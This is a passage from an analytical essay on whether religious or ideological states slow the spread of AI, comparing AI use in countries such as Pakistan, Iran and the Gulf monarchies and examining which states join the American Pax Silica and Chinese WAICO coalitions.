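Pakistan is a better test than the UAE of whether religious belief slows the spread of AI, because it has few foreign residents and its law allows the death penalty for insulting the Prophet. Misra and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of its working-age people used AI, but the share was 33% among those with internet access. Among working-age Americans, nearly all of whom are online, it was 26.3%. Pakistanis with internet access are probably richer and better educated than other Pakistanis, so the 33% figure likely overstates how many would use AI if everyone were online. Still, the figures suggest that the main obstacle to AI use in Pakistan is lack of internet access.

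In Iran, the share of people using AI rose by 31% between mid-2025 and early 2026, compared with about 18% worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Clerical rule and sanctions evidently didn't stop the growth. However, Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) describes the estimates for Iran, Russia and parts of China as especially uncertain because coverage there is limited.

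#### Attitudes to AI

Surveys also find that people in some religious or authoritarian countries view AI more favorably than Americans do. Microsoft cites a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which about 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese and 80% of Indonesian respondents expected AI products to do more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Most Indonesians are Muslim, and surveys regularly rank them among the world's most religious people.

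Ipsos surveys people online, so its Indonesian sample is richer and more urban than the country as a whole. People in China or the UAE may also hesitate to criticise a technology their rulers promote. Neither problem seems big enough to hide a widespread religious objection to AI, at least among people who are online.

### Using, hosting and inventing AI

Countries that lead in one kind of AI activity can trail in another. The United States trains the best models and has the most computing power, but it ranks 21st in AI use. The UAE ranks first in use and invests heavily, but its own models are well behind the best.

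The same split exists within the United States. Bénabou and colleagues found that patents were especially scarce in the Bible Belt, the strongly Protestant states of the South. Yet Musk's xAI put its giant Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas. Companies chose these places for land and power, and there is no sign that local churches' views on evolution affected the decision. Most of the leading laboratories, however, are still in and around San Francisco.

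If religion slows anything, it is most likely invention, where the statistical evidence is strongest. But that evidence predates modern AI and counts patents of every kind. To show that belief holds back AI research, a study would have to compare AI researchers or models across countries with similar wealth and universities.

### Afghanistan and North Korea

Afghanistan is one of two closed states that come closer to blocking AI. In September 2025 the Taliban cut fibre-optic internet in several provinces, and officials in Balkh said they wanted to prevent immorality. At the end of the month, the whole country lost internet and mobile service for about two days. The Taliban denied banning the internet and blamed worn-out cables for the outage. A 2024 morality law also forbids publishing images of living things, which would rule out most uses of an image generator.

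Afghanistan fits *Forbidden Fruits* better than the Gulf does, since it is poor and its rulers are very devout. Even so, the national shutdown disrupted banks, flights and aid work, and service came back within days. Afghanistan's poverty would keep AI use low under any government, so low use there can't show how much doctrine matters. The deliberate cuts in the provinces are better evidence.

North Korea is the most extreme case of a state using AI itself while giving the public almost no access to it. Ordinary people can reach only a domestic network, and the state can execute people for distributing South Korean films. Yet in August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its Claude model to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. These jobs earn the regime foreign currency.

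A state can keep AI from its people if it already controls their internet connection and accepts the economic cost. North Korea's rulers have a practical reason to do so as well as a doctrinal one, because news about life in South Korea would threaten them whatever their ideology.

### India, Israel and the United States

These three countries show what happens when religious parties or voters have real influence. Their governments get their authority from elections, so the countries are not ideological states as defined earlier.

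India's governing party wants Hindu culture at the centre of national life. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme that includes subsidised access to chips, and in February 2026 it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi. In 2023 the national textbook council removed evolution from a science book for 15- and 16-year-olds, officially to reduce students' workload. If religion did play a part, the government was removing science that contradicts scripture while still funding AI, which does not.

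In Israel, religious parties have often held the balance of power, and rabbinical courts control marriage between Jews. Israel still ranked 13th for AI use in early 2026, at 38.1%. Ultra-Orthodox Jews are about one in seven Israelis, and many carry phones that block most of the internet because their rabbis require it. A religious community can thus block AI for its own members without slowing its spread through the country much.

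In the United States, religious voters have restricted science when it conflicted directly with their beliefs. President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research and vetoed a bill to loosen the limits. As of 2020, eight states still banned or limited stem-cell research, according to Bénabou and colleagues. Training language models doesn't involve destroying embryos, so the same voters have had no comparable reason to stop it. That could change if many Christians came to see AI companions or conscious machines as an offence against God.

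### Will income matter more than doctrine?

The evidence so far suggests that income, electricity and internet access will explain more of the differences in AI use between countries than official religion or ideology will. Microsoft reports that 90% of people in richer countries have internet access, compared with 66% in poorer ones.

Language may also explain differences in AI use between countries. The share of South Koreans who use AI grew by 43% in less than a year, and Microsoft attributes much of that growth to models' improved Korean. OpenAI's free 2022 ChatGPT model scored 16 on a Korean university entrance test, while GPT-5 scored 100. Arabic or Persian speakers may use AI less if they get worse answers than English speakers, and a comparison that ignores language would make religion look like the cause.

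A shortage of chips at home limits a country's ability to train models, as it has in Iran and China. It needn't reduce use, because people in Norway, for example, can use a chatbot whose servers are in Virginia.

The prediction would be wrong if several rich ideological states fell ten points or more behind similar countries for years, even though their internet access and language support kept up. Kuwait is already close to that, but a single country could lag for other reasons. Saudi Arabia has moved the other way, climbing from 30th to 25th in the second quarter of 2026, the biggest rise of any country. Iran would offer another test if the United States lifted its sanctions. If Iran then had the money and access to buy chips but still refused to, doctrine would become the more likely explanation for its weak AI industry.

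### Which uses will states restrict?

Doctrine probably influences what people may do with AI more than whether they may use it. Rulers would probably restrict AI most on questions where the state claims the final word. China restricts its use for party history and political organising. Sunni authorities worry about using AI for fatwas, and the Catholic Church won't let a machine hear confession.

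AI companions are a poor test of whether religion slows the spread of AI, because secular governments restrict them too. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika in 2023, citing risks to children, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. If Saudi Arabia banned virtual girlfriends, the reason could be Islamic law or the same concern for children.

Controls on a chatbot's religious advice are better evidence that a state wants to protect doctrine than controls on political speech. Secular governments have little interest in what a chatbot says about inheritance under Islamic law, whereas any autocrat wants to suppress criticism. Political controls can still indicate a ruler's motives, depending on which topics they cover. A ruler who cares only about power would block calls to protest and ignore arguments about apostasy, while one who also wants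 to protect doctrine would filter both. Qatar's FanarGuard was trained on questions about apostasy and secularism, which fits the second kind of ruler.

Grok's national deployment in Saudi Arabia could refute the prediction that doctrine determines the restrictions on AI. The prediction would look wrong there if the kingdom let Grok issue religious rulings freely for years and policed only threats to the royal family.

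### Do states choose models they can adjust?

A state that cares about doctrine but can't train a frontier model should prefer a supplier that lets it change the model's answers. Open-weight models are the obvious choice, and China makes the best ones. DeepSeek's popularity seems to support this. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's share of chatbot use at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and reports strong growth in Iran. DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times higher than in other regions.

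These numbers mostly reflect individuals choosing a free app. Microsoft points out that DeepSeek did well where American services are restricted or people can't easily pay for them, and that partners such as Huawei promoted it in Africa. Users in Belarus also get answers filtered to suit the Chinese government rather than their own. Chatbot shares don't show how many governments run the model on their own servers, where they could adjust it.

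Governments that can afford any supplier provide better evidence, and their choices are mixed. Qatar adapted Google's open-weight Gemma for its Fanar platform. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, which they adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. But for some of their largest deployments, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI and Saudi Arabia chose xAI's Grok, and both companies keep control of their best models.

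The Gulf monarchies probably accept less control because the American models are better and because buying American helps them get chips and protection. They may not have to give up all control. OpenAI has offered governments customised versions of ChatGPT since 2025, so an American company can adjust a closed model if a customer is important enough, but the customer has to ask the company to do it.

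A state with no official doctrine may also want a model it can change. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme switched to Qwen, an open-weight model, as a base for models in South-East Asian languages. Adaptability is useful for more than censorship, so a government's choice of an open-weight model doesn't prove that it wants to protect a belief.

This is the weakest of the three predictions. It would be wrong if rich ideological states, given two models of similar quality, price and political convenience, regularly picked the one they couldn't adjust for public use. They haven't had that choice so far, because the best models are American and closed.

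#### China's draft export controls

China may soon make the choice harder. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the proposal, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

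The draft would therefore restrict the exports that give a foreign government the most control over a model. A ministry in Tehran could still send questions to a server in China, where the developer sets the filters, but installing a restricted Chinese model on its own servers could require a licence from Beijing.

The draft would treat open-weight models more leniently. It exempts technology that is already public, and nobody could recall the copies of Qwen and DeepSeek that people have downloaded anyway. New open releases would go through a simplified licensing process, but if that process delayed them by a few months, foreign governments would be left with older models. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

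China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The rules will change little if it grants licences readily. If it refuses many of them, other governments' reactions will help show whether they want cheap AI or control over its answers. They could get cheap AI from the Chinese apps, but to control the answers they would have to keep an older Chinese model, adapt an American open-weight one or pay to train their own.

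## Do states with similar beliefs join the same AI coalitions?

The United States and China are each recruiting governments into an AI coalition. If governments choose partners who share their beliefs, the Gulf monarchies should join the same coalition as Muslim states such as Pakistan and Brunei, and a different one from Israel. If they choose whoever sells them chips or defends them, Qatar and the UAE should join the American coalition even with Israel in it, and Iran should join the Chinese one.

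### Pax Silica

The American group is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF. The declaration is non-binding, as Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information noted in *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026).

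Qatar signed the declaration on 12 January 2026 as the eighth member, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. The UAE signed two days later in Abu Dhabi, The National (2026) reports. By August the declaration had 25 signatories.

A larger group of 35 governments signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), at a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June. The signatories support light regulation, joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and easier investment across borders. Signing doesn't make a country a member of Pax Silica. Bahrain signed without having joined the alliance, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The same article gives Pax Silica's membership as 35, but that is the number of governments that signed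 the statement.

In November 2026, ten members went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists Qatar, the UAE and Israel among the signatories.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. It is more formal than Pax Silica because it is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement. Its stated aims are cooperation on AI, global governance, and development that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

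On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a global AI co-operation body. They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports ten African and twelve Asian signatories.

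Eight more states signed two weeks later, bringing the total to at least 37: Iran, Brunei, Sudan, Togo, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Iranian state outlet PressTV still called Iran a founding member in *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

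WAICO's main attraction is probably access to training and computing. A Chinese research institute describes plans for a fund that would pay for both in developing countries, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

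The table shows where some relevant states stand. A dash means no known signature.

| State | Pax Silica declaration | June 2026 statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | — | — | — |
| UAE | January 2026 | Signed | — |
| Qatar | January 2026 | Signed | — |
| Bahrain | — | Signed | — |
| Kuwait and Oman | — | — | — |
| Iran | — | — | July 2026 |
| Pakistan | — | — | July 2026 |
| Indonesia | — | — | July 2026 |
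| Brunei | — | — | July 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | Signed | July 2026 |
| China | — | — | July 2026 |
| Holy See | — | — | — |

### How Muslim-majority states divide

Religion does not separate WAICO's members from the signatories of the Pax Silica declaration. At least six Muslim-majority states have joined WAICO (Brunei, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Sudan), and at least three have signed the declaration (Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE).

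Qatar is the hardest case to explain if shared beliefs determine which AI coalitions states join. It has no diplomatic relations with Israel, and in September 2025 Israel bombed Doha to try to kill Hamas leaders. Four months later, Qatar joined an AI coalition that Israel had helped to found. Qatar also hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, which predicts its choice much better than its beliefs do.

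The UAE has had relations with Israel since 2020, so it faced fewer obstacles to joining. The Emirati ambassador in Washington gave trust, prosperity, minerals and infrastructure as reasons for joining (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates joining*), all of which any government could have given.

American officials talked about the Gulf more in terms of security. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, praised the UAE's courage in an "incredibly trying time", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). nasser.bh's *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (2026) records that Bahrain signed the June statement during a visit by its national security adviser, who also commands the royal guard. Such a delegation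 is unusual for a text about start-ups and venture capital, but Bahrain is a small country that Iran has been attacking, which makes the choice natural.

Brunei is the cleanest comparison with the Gulf monarchies. It also has a hereditary Sunni ruler, oil and gas money, and Islam as its official religion, and its criminal code is stricter than the UAE's. Yet Brunei signed up to WAICO on the same day as Iran. The obvious difference is economic, since a Chinese company built the refinery that is Brunei's largest foreign investment. Security ties explain Brunei's choice less well, because the foreign troops stationed there are British, and Britain is in Pax Silica.

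Pakistan and Indonesia also fit the commercial explanation, because both have economic ties to China that are unrelated to Islam. Pakistan gets about four-fifths of its imported weapons from China, and Chinese companies own most of Indonesia's nickel refining.

#### The communist states

The best evidence for shared ideology comes from outside the Muslim world. At least four of the five countries ruled by communist parties have joined WAICO: China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam. Solidarity could explain this, but Cuba is under an American embargo, Laos owes China a great deal of money, and Vietnam imports more from China than from any other country, so all three would have had reason to join whatever China's ideology. Brazil, a democracy with no Marxist doctrine, also joined.

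### Why is Saudi Arabia missing?

Saudi Arabia still appears to be outside Pax Silica even though it depends on American chips and American protection, which suggests that suppliers and security ties do not decide everything. It was not a member in January 2026. Helberg had held a first round of talks in Riyadh by then, but he pointed out that the two countries already had a substantial AI agreement, according to Gulf News' *Major move*. In June, Saudi Arabia was still absent from the list of members in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). It was also absent from the San Francisco Declaration in November, though so were most Pax Silica members.

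Israel's membership could be keeping Saudi Arabia out of the coalition. The kingdom doesn't recognise Israel, and its king's standing rests partly on guarding Mecca and Medina. But Qatar doesn't recognise Israel either, and it joined.

A more mundane explanation is that Riyadh doesn't need the group. The kingdom negotiates directly with Washington and is a major non-NATO ally. The House Republican Policy Committee lists the benefits of that status in arms sales and military research, along with President Trump's approval of future F-35 sales. Saudi Arabia also likes to lead its own groups. It hosts the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of 16 states set up in Riyadh in 2020, where it doesn't have to compete with Japan or Britain for influence.

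Supplier and security ties are a better predictor of which side a state leans towards than of which agreements it signs. Saudi Arabia, for example, is about as close to Washington as Qatar is, though the table alone would not suggest it.

### Kazakhstan signs both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, signed for the country both times. About 70% of the population is Muslim, but the constitution makes the state secular, and religious doctrine doesn't seem to have influenced either decision. The government explained that it wants to process its critical minerals at home instead of exporting them raw, and to attract investment in data centres and manufacturing. Those aims, and its border with China, give Kazakhstan good reason to seek investment from both coalitions.

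Stanciuc reports that in August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. The draft warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It does not name China, but it rules out belonging to both Pax Silica and a rival framework. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), China replied that making countries choose sides serves nobody's interests. That position also suits China, which would gain from Kazakhstan's minerals either way.

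Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, but others keep ties with both sides less visibly. The UAE belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Iran. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders issued a joint statement that gave the United Nations the central role in AI governance, so the UAE and Iran have endorsed the same statement on AI. In March 2026, two months after the UAE joined Pax Silica, the Carnegie Endowment still counted it among the American allies that increasingly work with China on AI.

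### Do beliefs matter anywhere?

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO requires members to agree about religion or forms of government. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), describes Pax Silica's members as "like-minded", but the only shared values in the June statement are "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". The statement doesn't mention democracy or human rights, so an elected government and an unelected emirate can both sign it without contradicting their own political systems. WAICO's founders likewise limited their shared principles to the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered" approach.

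Shared beliefs probably don't determine which states join AI coalitions, since these coalitions have little religious or ideological content. UN votes are a fairer test of whether beliefs matter, because some are on issues covered by religious or ideological doctrine.

#### Insults to religion

In July 2023, after a man burned a Quran outside a mosque in Stockholm, Pakistan brought a resolution to the UN Human Rights Council. It urged governments to prevent and prosecute religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The council passed it by 28 votes to 12, with seven abstentions. Qatar, the UAE, Kazakhstan and Pakistan voted for it, as did China, Cuba and Vietnam. The United States, Britain and Finland voted against.

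Qatar and the UAE thus sided with China against governments that are now their partners in Pax Silica. The communist states share the Gulf monarchies' view that a state may punish offensive speech, though they had no religion to protect and China treats its own Muslims harshly. India, which is in Pax Silica and isn't communist or Muslim, also voted for the resolution.

The vote was not about AI, but the same question could easily arise with AI. The jurists who met in Doha in 2025 made respect for religious symbols a condition of lawful AI. If a chatbot produced a cartoon of Muhammad that spread worldwide, a resolution against such content would probably have much the same supporters.

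#### Cultural sovereignty

China offers governments an argument for content control that doesn't depend on Marxism. The Chinese institute that described WAICO's plans contrasts "digital civilisation pluralism" with the American export of a single standard. Roughly, this pluralism means that each civilisation should decide what content its AI systems may produce. The idea suits Saudi clerics as well as Chinese censors. It also resembles ICESCO's complaint that existing AI charters ignore local culture.

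ICESCO's charter is the clearest case of states grouping by belief. ICESCO's members, which include Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Pakistan and Iran, approved it together in March 2025, a year before Iran was firing missiles at some of the others. They were probably able to agree because the charter doesn't require them to contribute money, chips or minerals.

#### Human rights language

Governments that disagree about human rights have still accepted the same UN resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that calls for respect for human rights. No country, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, asked for a vote. Four months later the assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, again without a vote.

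This is weak evidence of what the governments believe. They can all accept the phrase because each interprets it differently, as the Chinese Communist Party does with "democracy". They would disagree openly if a text listed particular rights, such as the right to leave a religion or to criticise a ruler with a chatbot's help.

#### Autonomous weapons

In November 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five. Eight states abstained: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the UAE. They have no religion or ideology in common. Turkey, Israel, Iran and China are major makers of armed drones, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE buy them, so military interests explain most of the abstentions.

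The Holy See, which is a UN observer and can't vote, has asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons for years. By 2020 Human Rights Watch counted it among 30 governments that wanted one. Pakistan, Egypt, Iraq and Jordan were also on the list, but the Gulf monarchies were not. Shared religious beliefs are not the only possible explanation for this agreement, since the list also included officially communist Cuba and many countries that the weapons would be used against. Pakistan, for example, has a non-religious reason to want a ban because it worries about India's weapons.

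### The Holy See and Muslim governments

The Vatican has worked with Muslim states at the UN before. At the 1994 population conference in Cairo, its diplomats joined several Muslim governments, including Iran's, in resisting language that they thought would make abortion a right. In 2023, Pope Francis condemned the burning of the Quran in an interview with an Emirati newspaper.

There are fewer examples on AI. Muslim and Catholic leaders signed the Rome Call, but it was an agreement between religious figures and companies, and governments had only a small role. The Holy See and a group of Muslim states do not seem to have issued a joint text on AI. The obvious subjects for one are AI companions, sexual images and the role of the family, where the Vatican's teaching and the Gulf's laws are similar. The Vatican and the Gulf states would soon disagree about surveillance, because Leo XIV objects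 to algorithms that dominate people and Gulf police forces are keen buyers of surveillance technology.

### Paris and the United Nations

States sort themselves by belief even less in broader groups. China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Canada, Japan, India, the UAE and the Vatican all signed a statement on inclusive AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to a list from the Prime Minister of Canada, while the United States and Britain refused to sign.

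The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was a later, narrower attempt at a Paris agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, and six countries are too few to show whether states with similar beliefs join the same coalitions.

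At the UN, the main division is between the United States and nearly every other country. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American allies and China voted in favour. At a UN dialogue on AI in July, Washington and Beijing each promoted their own AI products. Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, The Next Web reports.

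### Is membership too cheap to mean anything?

Much of the evidence suggests that all these signatures require little of governments, and so reveal little about how they will behave. In March 2026 Carnegie noted that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds "few tangible outcomes to date". Even the San Francisco Declaration only creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

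Joining Pax Silica doesn't seem to gain a state much by itself. Qatar joined two days before the UAE, and Israel helped found it, but of the three only the UAE got the favoured export status that Washington granted in July.

Actions are more informative when they involve giving something up. In February 2026 Abu Dhabi's G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing, according to Middle East AI News. Letting a foreign government monitor its chips this way would take away some of the company's independence. Together with the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China, the proposal is much stronger evidence of the UAE's alignment than the declaration. WAICO has not yet faced a similar test, such as whether its members pay into the planned fund or whether China supplies Iran with computing that sanctions keep it from buying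 elsewhere.

The sceptic's point also weakens the case for shared beliefs. If signing requires nothing of a state, a devout government could easily have signed up with its co-religionists, and Qatar and the UAE could easily have stayed out of a group that includes Israel, but neither happened. If Washington sends the draft letter and acts on it, Kazakhstan will have to give something up, and its decision will then be more informative than either of its signatures is now.

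### Which coalitions are likely?

States will probably keep following their suppliers and protectors on chips, minerals and data centres. Qatar and the UAE have too much American hardware and too many American troops to leave the American side, and Iran has no alternative to China. The war makes states on both sides less likely to switch. In November 2026 the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned another Iranian attack on Bahrain, so the three states seem unlikely to share data centres.

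China should be able to win large majorities on access to AI for poorer countries, with support from devout, secular and communist governments. These coalitions are likely to be loose, because their members have little in common beyond wanting cheaper technology.

Shared beliefs probably matter most for non-binding rules on content. The most likely coalition is Muslim states, China and Russia supporting a resolution against AI that insults religion or ignores national culture. The Vatican would probably sympathise with the part about religion. The Gulf monarchies could support the resolution while still importing American chips. A treaty on autonomous weapons would divide the same states differently, with the Holy See and Pakistan in favour and the Gulf states that buy drones reluctant.

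This forecast would look much weaker if a rich Gulf state gave up American chips to join a group of Muslim governments, or if Iran and Saudi Arabia pooled money or computing power for a shared Islamic model, which would cost them far more than signing a charter.
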